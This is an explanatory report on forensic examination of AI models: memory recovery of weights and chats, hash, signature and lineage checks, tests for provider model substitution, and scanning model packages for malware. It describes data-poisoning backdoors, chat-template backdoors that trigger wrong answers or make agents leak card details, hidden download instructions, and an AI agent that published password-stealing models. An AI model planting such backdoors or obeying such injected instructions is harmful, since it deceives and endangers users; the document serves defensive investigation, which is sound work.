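Even regular checkpoints can miss the model that caused the harm, because some models keep learning on the device that runs them. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Apple's Face ID, which takes pictures of its user after a correct passcode and retrains on them. It also mentions Tesla's continuous updates to the models in its cars. If a model learns from data its own device collects, its weights will come to differ from those in every other device, and the manufacturer's stored copy will not contain what it has learned since it left the factory. A stored copy may also be unusable because the file on the disk is encrypted, or out of reach because the device loads its model from a server in a country where the investigator has no authority.

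The current weights of such a model may exist only in memory and may change within minutes, so they do not belong near the bottom of the order of volatility. Oygenblik and colleagues built a tool called AiP to recover them. It needs a copy of the computer's main memory and a copy of its GPU's memory, both taken while the model is running. In their experiments, they copied the main memory with LiME and the GPU's memory with a debugging feature of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs. The CUDA feature works through a channel that opens when the program starts, so it may not be available on a machine that wasn't set up for it before the incident. Using it also stops the program, which would be dangerous in a moving car.

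AiP then works in three phases. It first looks for the object that represents the model. Most AI software uses the programming language Python, which keeps track of objects in memory so that it can clear away those no longer in use. AiP finds the Python program in the operating system's list of running processes, then searches the objects that Python is tracking for one that has the parts of a neural network, such as layers with names and sizes. In one test it had to process more than 390,000 Python objects.

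The second phase recovers the tensors, the blocks of numbers that hold the weights. The model object usually describes each layer but may have no direct link to its numbers, so AiP searches the memory for tensors that fit the description. The first layer of one traffic-sign model has the shape 3 × 3 × 3 × 32, so its tensor must contain 864 numbers. AiP found three candidates and rejected two because they did not point to valid GPU memory and the program was no longer using them. GPU memory would be almost unreadable on its own, since it holds long runs of numbers with no markers between layers. The main memory contains the addresses and sizes needed to separate the layers.

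In the third phase, AiP rebuilds the model on the investigator's computer. The old memory addresses are useless there, so AiP copies the weights into plain arrays, creates an empty model with the same layers, checks that each array has the right length and loads the weights into the model. The investigator can then run any white-box test on the rebuilt model without touching the original device again.

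### How well AiP works

Oygenblik and colleagues tested the recovery on 30 models, built from five network designs in three versions each of TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two leading software frameworks. The largest had about 94.6 million weights. AiP recovered every layer and weight of all 30, and each rebuilt model had the same accuracy on test data as the running one. Recovery took between 1 and 11 minutes for PyTorch models and between 17 minutes and almost 6 hours for TensorFlow models, whose data is scattered more widely in memory. Two slightly different models can have the same accuracy, so an investigator with access to the original device should also check that the rebuilt and running models give the same answer to each test input.

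They also simulated an attack on a self-driving car that continues to learn on the road. The manufacturer tests the car's traffic-sign model for backdoors before release, but an attacker later slips images with a trigger into its training batches, and the car misreads a sign and crashes. The experiment used two networks and four kinds of trigger (a patch, a pattern, a pixel change and a watermark), with 6, 10 or 16% of the images poisoned. Each trigger was meant to make the model classify the image as a speed limit sign.

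Four triggers, two networks and three rates make 24 poisoned models, which is also the number in the paper's results table. The text speaks of 32 correct detections, but this matches the table's total number of rows, eight of which are for models without poison. The results for the 24 were as follows:

| Trigger | Attack success, ResNet152 | Attack success, MobileNetV1 | White-box test found the right class | White-box false alarms | Black-box test found the right class |
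|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 98.4–99.4% | 98.7–99.6% | 6 of 6 | 1 | 0 of 6 |
| Pattern | 6.1–12.9% | 3.6–10.0% | 6 of 6 | 0 | 0 of 6 |
| Pixel | 34.2–69.6% | 1.3–9.9% | 6 of 6 | 1 | 0 of 6 |
| Watermark | 79.2–88.1% | 90.1–91.2% | 6 of 6 | 2 | 0 of 6 |

The white-box test was Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small change that would make a model put inputs of any kind into one class. Oygenblik and colleagues ran it on the 24 models that AiP had rebuilt and found the speed limit backdoor in all of them. In four of these models, the test also flagged a class with no backdoor, either stop signs or the background. Counted by class, its recall was 100% and its precision was 24 out of 28, or 86%. The false alarms were fairly easy to spot because their proposed changes were much larger than those for the real backdoor.

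The black-box test, AEVA, used only the models' answers and detected nothing. It scores each class for abnormality and raises an alarm above 4.0, but the speed limit class never scored higher than 2.572. AEVA also took 41 to 58 hours per model, while the white-box method, Neural Cleanse, took about an hour and a half, plus up to six hours for the recovery. This was only one black-box method at its usual threshold, and another might do better.

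The perfect score also warrants some caution. Neural Cleanse flagged the speed limit class in all 24 models, even though the trigger worked less than 13% of the time in 9 of them and only 1.3% of the time in one. The attacker always targeted that class, so a test that tended to flag it for some other reason would have scored just as well. Testing clean models would reveal such a tendency. The table shows no alarms for clean models, but it also gives no running times for them, so it is unclear whether anyone ran the tests on them. Varying the target class would have made the result more convincing.

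In a further experiment, Oygenblik and colleagues copied the memory of two models every 300 seconds while the models were learning, and poisoned 10% of the training images from the fifth copy to the eighth. Within the first poisoned interval, the attack's success rate rose from almost zero to about 98% in one model and 100% in the other, while accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. After clean training resumed, the backdoors remained for the ten minutes until the experiment ended.

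A stored copy can therefore become misleading within minutes, since a checkpoint from five minutes earlier would have had no backdoor. This poisoning was fast, however. An attacker who poisoned 0.1% of each batch for a year would be harder to catch, and the experiment does not show whether Neural Cleanse would find the resulting backdoor.

If an investigator finds a trigger in the rebuilt model, they can check photographs of the crash site for the same mark on a real sign. A match would connect the weights to the accident, though not to the person who poisoned the data.

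AiP also has practical limits. The investigator must reach the machine before it loses power. The tests covered versions 2.2 to 2.4 of TensorFlow and 1.6 to 1.11 of PyTorch. To use AiP with a newer version, an investigator has to add definitions of how that version arranges its data. Oygenblik and colleagues needed three to five extra definitions for each version they added. Some systems run their models in secure enclaves, areas of memory that other software on the machine cannot read. AiP could work on a copy of this memory, but the investigator would first have to find a way to make one.

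### Can investigators recover language models this way?

The original tests of AiP covered image classifiers and a small network that sorts film reviews. Two later projects extend memory recovery to large language models.

*Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness of AiP. If a developer has added unusual layers to a model, the weights are useless without the code for those layers. The paper's tool, Zen, also recovers the model's compiled Python code from memory. It compares the code and the network's structure with a library of well-known open models, picks the closest relative, and alters a fresh copy of that relative to match the recovered model. In tests on 21 models, Zen identified the right relative every time and got all 21 running again, including Llama 2 (6.7 billion weights) and Llama 3 (8 billion). However, all 21 had a relative in the library,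 so the tests do not show how Zen performs on a model without one.

The evidence for the Llama models is also weaker than for the image models. The researchers gave them 100 random text samples and checked by hand whether the output was reasonable and took account of the context. This check might catch a few damaged layers but could easily miss slightly wrong weights. The Llama tests used the published weights, with no hidden backdoor. So investigators can recover language models of this size from memory, at least when the models run in Python on a single machine with an ordinary GPU and no hardware encryption of its memory. Neither tool was tested on a system like those that run the largest commercial models, which are spread over many GPUs, and an investigator would have to copy the memory of all of them at nearly the same moment.

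In *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*, Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues recover the conversation instead of the weights. They ran three small language models in ten Android apps, deleted each chat and copied the app's memory. In all 60 sessions, their tool ORISA recovered every token still in the context window, the limited number of tokens a model can take into account at once. On average, it also recovered 38% of the older tokens that had dropped out. From one app, it retrieved the standing instructions that the app had placed before the user's messages. An investigator might recover injected text in the same way, even if nobody had logged it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun put this kind of evidence in the first two steps of their order and expect it to need preparation before the incident. ORISA recovered it from these phones without such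 preparation, as long as the app was still running and new text had not overwritten the old.

ORISA can also restart the deleted conversation, so that an investigator can ask the model new questions. Xu and colleagues asked 450 questions in original and restarted sessions, and the two sets had the same numbers of right and wrong answers. But 150 of the questions were about facts that nobody had told the model, and it made up answers to 26 of them, both before and after the restart. Xu and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that investigators can treat the restarted session's answers as credible evidence. The recovered text is good evidence of what the user and the model wrote, but the model's new answers are better treated as leads to check against that text.

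ORISA takes the model file from the phone's disk and recovers only the conversation from memory, so it would miss tampering in which an attacker changed the weights in memory but not the file on disk.

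## Checking whether the model is the approved one

Suppose the investigator has copied the hospital's server and has the file of the surgery classifier that was running in March. With the file, the investigator may need only minutes to find out whether this is the version the hospital tested and released. A company that rents a model from a provider has to infer the answer from the model's outputs, which is slower and much less certain.

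### Hashes, file times and logs

The investigator works on the copy, in this order:

1. Compute the file's hash and compare it with the one in the owner's offline record. An intruder who replaced the model could also have replaced a hash stored beside it.
2. Do the same for the files that accompany the weights, such as the configuration and, for a language model, the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. If someone changes the order of the labels in a configuration file, sound weights will give wrong answers.
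3. If the owner signed the model, check the signature.
4. If a hash differs, find out when the file changed. The last-modified time gives a first estimate, but copying a file can reset it and an intruder can set it to any date. Backups are more reliable. If Sunday's backup contains the approved model and Monday's does not, the change happened in between.
5. Search the logs from that interval for download and copy commands. If a command points to an online repository, download the same version and compare its hash with that of the deployed file. The repository's history may show which account uploaded it.
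6. Find the account that wrote the file to the server, and look for a release note or change request that authorized it.

Edwards and colleagues also advise checking the server for malware. This matters for the last step because an account name shows which login was used, but someone may have stolen the password.

A model file rebuilt from memory will almost certainly have a different hash from the approved file even if every weight is correct, so the investigator should hash or compare the arrays of weights instead.

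### What a signature proves

A matching hash shows that two files are the same, and a digital signature also shows who vouched for them. The publisher creates the signature with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, which the publisher shares. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to do this for AI models, developed under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. The publisher lists the hash of every file in the model's folder and signs the list. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing leaves the model unchanged.

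Publishers can sign a model with an ordinary key or through a free service called Sigstore. With Sigstore, the publisher logs in, receives a short-lived certificate, and signs with it. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) explains that a public log records each signing, which gives the investigator a date and an identity from outside the hospital's own systems. Edwards and colleagues had proposed a blockchain for much the same purpose but did not expect developers to adopt it widely soon.

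A valid signature shows that whoever controlled the key or account signed these exact bytes, but the model may still be unsafe. On OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, mentions interns who sabotaged their colleagues' training jobs by altering a checkpoint. If the colleagues had signed the finished model, the signature would have been valid. The signature on a malicious repository that imitates a well-known model would also be valid if the impostor signed it under their own name. The investigator therefore has to check that the signer is the expected one.

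The first stable version of the signing software came out in April 2025. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, has tried signing models automatically on upload. But in July 2026 Maruseac still listed model hubs, software frameworks and programs such as Ollama among the places that needed to adopt signing. For now, an investigator will often find no signature, and a missing signature is not evidence of tampering.

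### Harmless reasons for a different hash

Converting a model to another file format changes its hash even if the weights stay the same. Authorized fine-tuning changes the hash too, and so does quantization, which compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. If the allowed values are multiples of 0.05, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.15. People who run language models on their own computers usually use such compressed files, often made by someone other than the original developer, whose signature covers only the original file.

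The obvious way to check a compressed model is to compress the approved model again and compare the result with the deployed file. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined whether outsiders could do this for 198 of the most downloaded compressed-model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site. None recorded everything needed. Nineteen named the version of the compression program, but none fully described how the program was built for the computer that ran it.

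Compressing the same model can produce different bytes on different machines, even when nobody has tampered with it. Some processors multiply and add in one step and round once, while others round after each operation. The small difference can change the scale the program uses for a whole block of weights. Liu and Tsai compressed one model on two kinds of computer, and the files differed for three of the four formats they tried. When they switched off the combined multiply-and-add operation, the files matched for all four. Switching it off caused no measurable loss of quality in the one format they checked.

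They also tried to reproduce eight compressed files from four better-documented repositories. Using only the published description, they succeeded with one. Once they also had the build setting for the combined operation and a list of the precision used in each layer, they reproduced seven exactly on a standard PC processor. To be able to repeat this check, an owner should record both, along with the program version, any calibration data and the hash of the finished file.

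When a file nearly matches, the investigator should keep looking for the settings that reproduce it exactly, because small differences can hide tampering. Liu and Tsai found that random tampering could go unnoticed among legitimate differences if it affected fewer than about 0.2% of the weights. Their statistical test missed a targeted edit to the part of the model that represents individual tokens.

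### Comparing weights layer by layer

If the hashes differ and nobody can reproduce the deployed file, the investigator can compare its weights with those of the approved model. For each layer, let W be the approved weights and W′ the deployed ones. The relative difference is

d = ‖W′ − W‖ / ‖W‖

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If nothing changed, d is 0. If the two layers are unrelated but have weights of similar size, spread around zero, the squared difference is about twice ‖W‖² and d is about √2, or 1.4. Typical patterns look like this:

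| Change | Differences between the weights | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Format conversion | None, once the arrays are in the same order | The conversion record |
| Compression | Small, in nearly every compressed layer, and within the rounding error | Whether repeating the compression gives the same file |
| Fine-tuning | Usually small; confined to some layers if the developer froze the others | Who ran the training, on what data, and with whose permission |
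| Direct edit | Perhaps a single layer or a few rows, with the rest identical | Access logs, then tests for a backdoor |
| Unrelated replacement | About 1.4 in most layers, or layers of different sizes | Where the file came from |

These patterns show what kind of change occurred, but a change with a small d can still be harmful. Authorized fine-tuning and fine-tuning that adds a backdoor can look the same in this table, although differences in the models' internal activity may help tell them apart. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore treat weight comparison as an indicator, not proof, of what caused an incident.

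The comparison can also make a model that gives the same answers look different. The ten middle units of the iris network have no natural order, so someone could shuffle them, together with their connections, in any of 3,628,800 ways without changing any answers. Most layers would then appear unrelated to the originals.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

Lineage tests look for subtler signs of common origin. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turn the lack of order among units to their advantage. If two models started from separate random weights, shuffling the units of one should make it neither more nor less similar to the other on average. The investigator makes, say, 99 shuffled copies of the deployed model, counts the number m that resemble the approved model at least as closely as the unshuffled one does, and computes

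p = (1 + m) / (1 + 99)

If m is 0, p is 0.01, so two independently trained models would give such a result at most once in 100 tests. The investigator can therefore choose the false-alarm rate in advance. The test still works after long fine-tuning, but an attacker could defeat it by shuffling the units. Zhu and colleagues offer a second test that tolerates deliberate disguise, though its p-values are not exact. This second test can also find which parts two models share. For example, it identified the parts of Llama 3.1-8B that its developer had reused to initialize the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

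In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) remove a pattern that training produces in all models of a certain design, then compare what is left. Their score separated fine-tuned, pruned and compressed descendants from unrelated models on every benchmark pair, for an AUROC of 1.0. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one.) The score also excluded distilled models, which learn to imitate another model's answers without inheriting its weights. On public versions of LLaMA-2, it correctly identified three related models and seven unrelated ones. Seven unrelated models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a test with a 35% false-alarm rate would still get all seven right about 5% of the time.

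For the surgery classifier, a lineage test could rule out a swap for an unrelated model. It could not establish that the deployed model is the approved one, because a careful attacker would start from a copy of the approved model. The result would be "related", which is correct but does not show whether anyone authorized the changes.

Some lineage tests need no access to the suspect model beyond its outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) checks how often two models choose the same next token on random prompts, and compares this rate with the rate for unrelated models. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) looks for traces of the order in which the original model was trained on its data, so the tester needs a record of at least part of that order.

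### Testing a model through its provider's interface

A customer who suspects that a provider has switched models can't reliably check by asking the chatbot what it is. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) used system prompts to tell three non-Llama models that they were Llama, and the models usually said they were. Without such prompts, models could name their family and developer but could rarely state their size or whether they had been compressed.

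A better test compares many answers with those of a reference, such as a trusted copy of the model. Suppose the reference gives the expected answer to 90% of a set of 200 prompts. The same model behind the provider's interface should score about 200 × 0.9 = 180. If the prompts are treated as independent, the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 4.2. A score of 160 is 20 / 4.2 = 4.7 standard deviations below expectation, and the same model would score that low by chance less than once in 50,000 tests.

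This calculation assumes the 90% is exact. If the customer estimated it from a single run of 200 prompts, the reference score is uncertain too. The standard deviation of the difference is then about 6.0, and the gap shrinks to 3.3 standard deviations. That is still strong evidence of a difference, but running the reference several times would make it stronger.

A provider can get a low score without malice, and even without using another model. It may have compressed the right model, added standing instructions, changed the randomness of its word choice, or cut answers short by mistake. A server fault like those at Anthropic in 2025 could also lower the score. The customer can test some of these explanations by repeating the prompts on the reference with different settings. If one of those settings lowers the reference's score to 160, substitution is no longer the only good explanation.

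The test can also miss a substitution. If the provider sends only 10% of requests to a cheaper model that gets 60% of the prompts right, the expected score falls from 180 to 174. That drop is only 1.4 standard deviations, which is too small to safely accuse the provider.

### Comparing whole answers

Scoring each answer as right or wrong discards most of the information in it. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the full text instead. They collect about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from the provider and from the reference, then count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. The test statistic is

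MMD = K(reference, reference) + K(provider, provider) − 2K(reference, provider)

where K is the average number of matching positions. If pairs of answers match in 12 positions on average, whichever source they come from, the result is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If answers from different sources match in only 9, it is 6. (These counts are invented.) Shuffling the answers between the two groups shows how large a value chance alone could produce.

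At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median recall of 77.4% for models that Gao and colleagues had compressed or watermarked. They then tried it on 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider offers a particular model) for Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights that Meta, Llama's developer, had published, while chance would explain only one or two. Compression, a watermark or an error in the provider's software could have caused the differences, but the test cannot distinguish between these causes.

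The reference answers can also come from the same provider at an earlier date. A company that saves answers to a fixed set of prompts each week could use this method to find out when a rented model changed, even if it has never had the weights.

Partial substitution is much harder to detect. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a model's answers with answers from a compressed version, Gao's test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, no better than its false-alarm rate. A provider could also recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, so an investigator should use prompts that resemble the customer's ordinary requests.

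*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tackles both partial substitution and honest differences in settings. The auditor needs a copy of the claimed model. For each answer from the provider, the copy shows how improbable each token was, and the auditor adds these surprises up to get

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

An unusual setting tends to shift z for all the answers, whereas a substitute model used only occasionally produces a few very surprising answers. The auditor therefore adjusts the assumed randomness setting until the z values average about zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the alarm threshold, the auditor runs the genuine model under 16 to 19 plausible configurations.

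With 200 requests per audit, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 endpoints that the researchers judged honest. To measure recall, they mixed real answers from cheaper models into answers from the genuine one. When 10% of the answers came from a substitute, the method detected at least 69% of cases in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. It detected none in one combination, even with 400 requests. In that combination, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, run on its developer's own platform with default settings. So a pass doesn't rule out substitution by a closely related model. The researchers also excluded ten endpoints that used heavy compression, added their own instructions or ignored the requested randomness, and an endpoint under investigation might do any of these.

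### Resellers that may not serve the named model

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries that the official providers exclude. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and tested three of them on eight models each. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends selected questions to a model and finds the closest match in a library of known models. For 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.8%), the closest match was not the advertised model.

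Zhang and colleagues estimated the error rates by setting up three honest endpoints and three with known substitutes. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions, while Gao's test wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%. These false-alarm rates make it very unlikely that all 11 mismatches were errors. But the trial covered only three kinds of substitution. LLMmap can also name only models in its library, so its label for a model outside it may be wrong.

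Only some of the mismatches look like cheating to save money. Two resellers' versions of GPT-5 resembled a small open model, GLM-4-9B, which fits that explanation well. In four other cases, the fingerprint matched a newer or larger model than the customer had asked for, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. One of the largest drops in quality occurred in a model with the right fingerprint. All three services' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the correct name, but they answered about 37% of a set of medical questions correctly, compared with 84% for the official service. Zhang and colleagues say their evidence does not establish what the operators intended. An investigator would need the reseller's routing rules, its bills from upstream providers or its internal messages to establish that.

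### Binding each output to a model version

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's proposed remedy, model version attestation, would replace much of this guesswork with a record that the customer can check. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that the server's operator cannot secretly alter, can produce this record. When the service starts, the hardware hashes the software and the weights and signs the result with a key that the operator cannot reach. For the record to serve as evidence, the service would also have to link the signed hash to each answer, along with the time, the settings and any documents the model used. An investigator could then check months later whether the harmful answer came from the approved version. The provider would have to reveal only the hash of the weights.

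Cai and colleagues measured how much the protected hardware slowed a language model with 8 billion weights running on one GPU. With 64 simultaneous requests, the model produced 3% fewer tokens per second and took 16% longer to begin an answer. With a single request, it produced 15% fewer tokens per second. They did not test a large model spread over many GPUs.

Getting providers to take part may be a bigger obstacle than the cost. They need suitable chips and have to let customers check the signed statements. Someone also has to publish the hashes of the approved weights and open the serving software to inspection, so that outsiders know what the hashes stand for. If the service runs a compressed model, the attested hash belongs to the compressed file, and the provider must show separately that this file came from the approved weights. OpenSSF plans to let publishers record that link in a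 future version of its signature format. Customers would have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the EU's AI Act does not define this kind of attestation.

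## Searching the model's files for hidden code and instructions

A matching hash doesn't rule out malicious code, because the approved model may already have contained it. This could happen if the hospital built its classifier on a model from a public website. The investigator therefore searches the weights and every file that came with them, even when the hashes match. The investigator works on a copy and starts without loading the model, because loading alone can run an attacker's code.

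### Where a package can hold something harmful

A model package has four main hiding places. Some files contain saved Python objects that can run code as they load. Scripts may accompany the model to install or start it. A language model usually has a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. Some formats also allow extra bytes at the end of a file, where no loader looks. The file format rules out some of these:

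| Format | Code that runs on loading | Chat template | Unread bytes at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle-based files (.pkl, and many .pt, .pth and .bin files) | Possible, unless the loader accepts only weights | In a separate file | Possible |
| Safetensors | Excluded | In a separate file | Excluded |
| GGUF | Excluded by design, though flawed software has allowed it | Inside the model file | Possible |

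GGUF is the usual format for language models that people run on their own computers. Safetensors is a simpler format for weights, and its loader rejects any file unless the listed tensors fill it exactly, according to Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. Anyone can put a script in the same folder as a model, whatever its format. An attacker can also write data into the least significant bits of the weights, but needs a separate program to extract it.

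### Code that runs when the model loads

Pickle is a common Python method of saving objects, and Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes it as the default format for PyTorch weights. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and some of them import a Python function and call it. Rebuilding tensors requires such calls, but an attacker can use them to call a function that runs system commands.

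An examiner can begin with the file's size, since a model with 1 billion weights normally takes up about 2 GB. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a supposed language model whose weight file was only 10,240 bytes. The file held a pickle that connected the victim's computer to a remote server.

The next step is to list the pickle's instructions without running them, using a disassembler such as Python's pickletools. An ordinary weight file imports a few functions for rebuilding tensors and dictionaries. Imports that run system commands, open network connections or run text as code need an explanation, although Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that code inside model weights is not always malicious.

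An error during this check is a reason to examine the file more closely. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) reports on two models whose makers had deliberately broken the pickle partway through. Hugging Face's scanner reported an error at the break but did not flag the dangerous functions before it. Python runs the instructions in order, so the malicious code ran before loading failed. The models had apparently been online for more than eight months. Hugging Face removed them and improved the scanner.

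The examiner also lists every script in the package and searches the configuration for entries that point to Python files. In Hugging Face's transformers library, such an entry can replace the normal loading code with the publisher's own. The library runs the publisher's code only if the user has set the trust_remote_code option.

In November 2026, an AI agent called ARTEX used this method when it published a fake Llama model that collected passwords and keys from any computer that loaded it. JFrog Security Research reported the attack in *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, which ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes. The model's configuration pointed to malicious Python files, two pickle files contained the same code, and the chat template was written to break out of the software that runs it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the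 agent tested the model on its own machine and leaked its own keys. Five hours later, the same account published a second malicious model, which had no weights. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog knew of no real victim and did not identify the person directing the agent.

Whether the package could do harm depends on the server that loads it. PyTorch 2.6 and later block the two pickles by default, and transformers blocks the template's escape attempt, but some servers run templates without that protection. An investigator needs the library versions and settings from the day of the incident to find out whether the code could have run.

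Sometimes the package contains only the first step of an attack. In May 2026 a repository imitated Privacy Filter, an OpenAI model that removes personal information from text. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that the repository included a script that downloaded and ran password-stealing software on Windows. The script fetched its next command from a public text-sharing service, so the attackers could change the malware without changing the repository (The Hacker News, 2026). Two people who downloaded identical files on different days could have received different malware. To identify which malware a victim received, an investigator needs the victim's disk, memory or network records.

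### Instructions in the chat template

A chat template normally marks which parts of the conversation come from the user, the assistant and the application. It can also add text that never appears in the chat window. GGUF files store the template in their metadata, while packages in other formats usually keep it in tokenizer_config.json or chat_template.jinja.

A flaw in llama-cpp-python, a program that runs GGUF models, let a malicious chat template execute code on the computer. The developers fixed it in 2024, but a template can still manipulate the model's answers without gaining access to the rest of the computer. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* by adding fewer than ten lines to the templates of 18 language models and leaving the weights unchanged. When the user's message contained "please answer precisely", the added lines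 inserted a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers.

The researchers asked each model 500 factual questions in each of four conditions: with the original or poisoned template, and with or without the trigger phrase. Average accuracy was 89.6% with the original template and no trigger. The trigger phrase alone or the poisoned template alone changed accuracy by less than 2 percentage points on average. With both, average accuracy fell to 14.8%. The wrong answers were fluent. For instance, when asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, one model answered medicine instead of the priesthood.

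In a second test, a different trigger made the template add an instruction to include a link to the attacker's website. The models included a visible link about 90% of the time, a link in a hidden comment 81% of the time and an encoded link 67% of the time. They never included one unless the template was poisoned and the trigger was present. Three models gave similar results when run in four different programs, so switching programs offers no protection.

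The attack can also control agents. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, two of three models carried out the attacker's goal in 61% and 69% of triggered runs. The third, Qwen3-8B, did so in 19%. When it failed, it had often run out of space while reasoning or concentrated on the user's task. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. In a separate demonstration, a shopping agent sent the customer's card details to the attacker in all four triggered trials and still completed the purchase.

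In a replay, a poisoned template that came with the approved model looks the same as a backdoor in the weights. The investigator can tell them apart by running the same weights with the suspicious template and then with the original developer's template. If the failure disappears with the developer's template, the weights are probably not the cause.

The examiner can also check the template without running the model:

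1. Extract the template from the victim's own file. Pillar Security, which described this attack in 2025, warns that a repository can display a clean template while the downloaded file contains another.
2. Compare it line by line with the template in the original developer's repository.
3. Read every difference, looking for a test of the user's words followed by an added instruction.
4. In an isolated environment, run both templates on the logged conversations, including those that failed, and compare the text they produce.

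Step 2 often turns up harmless changes. People edit templates to work around a software bug, to let the model use tools, or by accident, according to a template-checking tool's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Companies also add their own standing instructions. However, Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates among more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face, so an examiner could prioritize a template that appears in just one repository.

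Step 4 is useful because attackers can disguise the code. Fogel and colleagues note that an attacker could encode the trigger phrase or spread the test for it over several parts of the template. But the template must still put the malicious instruction, in some form, into the text that the model receives. This check works only if one of the logged conversations contains the trigger, because without it a malicious template can produce the same text as a clean one.

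### Bytes that no loader reads

Near the beginning of a GGUF file is a table of its tensors. From this table an examiner can calculate where the data should end:

end of data = start of data section + offset of the farthest tensor + length of that tensor

Suppose the data section starts at 6 MB, and its last tensor starts 4,900 MB into the section and is 100 MB long. The data should then end at 5,006 MB. If the file is 5,018 MB long, programs that run the model never read the last 12 MB. A few bytes at the end can be ordinary padding, but 12 MB is enough for a complete program. A real check should use exact byte counts.

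This calculation takes seconds and works even if the examiner does not recognize the hidden data, but it does not show what the data is. The examiner therefore copies the extra bytes to a separate file, hashes them and analyses them on an isolated machine. The bytes may be compressed or encrypted, so they could be harmful even if the examiner finds no familiar program signature.

### The Mir2k case

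In November 2026, an account called Mir2k combined unread bytes with a poisoned template. Düzgün, who publishes security research under the name Malspark, discovered the attack by scanning all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. By the next day, the models had been downloaded 2,428 times in total.

According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), Mir2k created 14 repositories on 22 November, 12 of them empty and named after models that people expected soon. The other two offered "uncensored" language models, which answer requests that the original versions refuse. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) dates these uploads to 22 and 24 November.

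Both files had a Windows trojan after the last tensor. In the first, Mir2k added about half a megabyte of filler after the trojan, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the second, Mir2k compressed the trojan, which removed its recognizable signature. The templates were still clean, the models worked normally, and nothing in them would have started the trojan.

On 26 November Mir2k replaced both templates. The new ones added a hidden message telling the model to begin every reply with a line of PowerShell, the command language built into Windows. If the user copied and ran that line, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. Loading the model or chatting with it did not start the trojan.

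The trojan, called ollie, could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam, and it mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle. A scheduled task restarted it every ten minutes. It also marked its own process as critical, so that ending the process would crash Windows. An investigator who did this before copying the computer's memory could lose the evidence held there.

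The second account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small language model intended for agents. If the user's last message contained "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack could work only if the model obeyed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

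### Finding out which version the victim had

Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model received the trojan, but the activating template depended on the date. Mir2k changed the templates twice on 26 November, about nine hours apart according to Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*. This gives three versions:

| Time of download | Trojan in the file | Chat template |
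|---|---|---|
| Before the first change on 26 November | Yes | Clean |
| Between the two changes | Yes | Active; the command looks for the model in a fixed place in the Downloads folder |
| After the second change | Yes | Active; the command searches the user's whole profile folder |

An investigator who looked at the repository on 27 November would have seen an active template, even if the victim had downloaded the model on the 25th and never received that template. If the trojan was running on that victim's computer anyway, the investigator would have to look for a later download or another route of infection.

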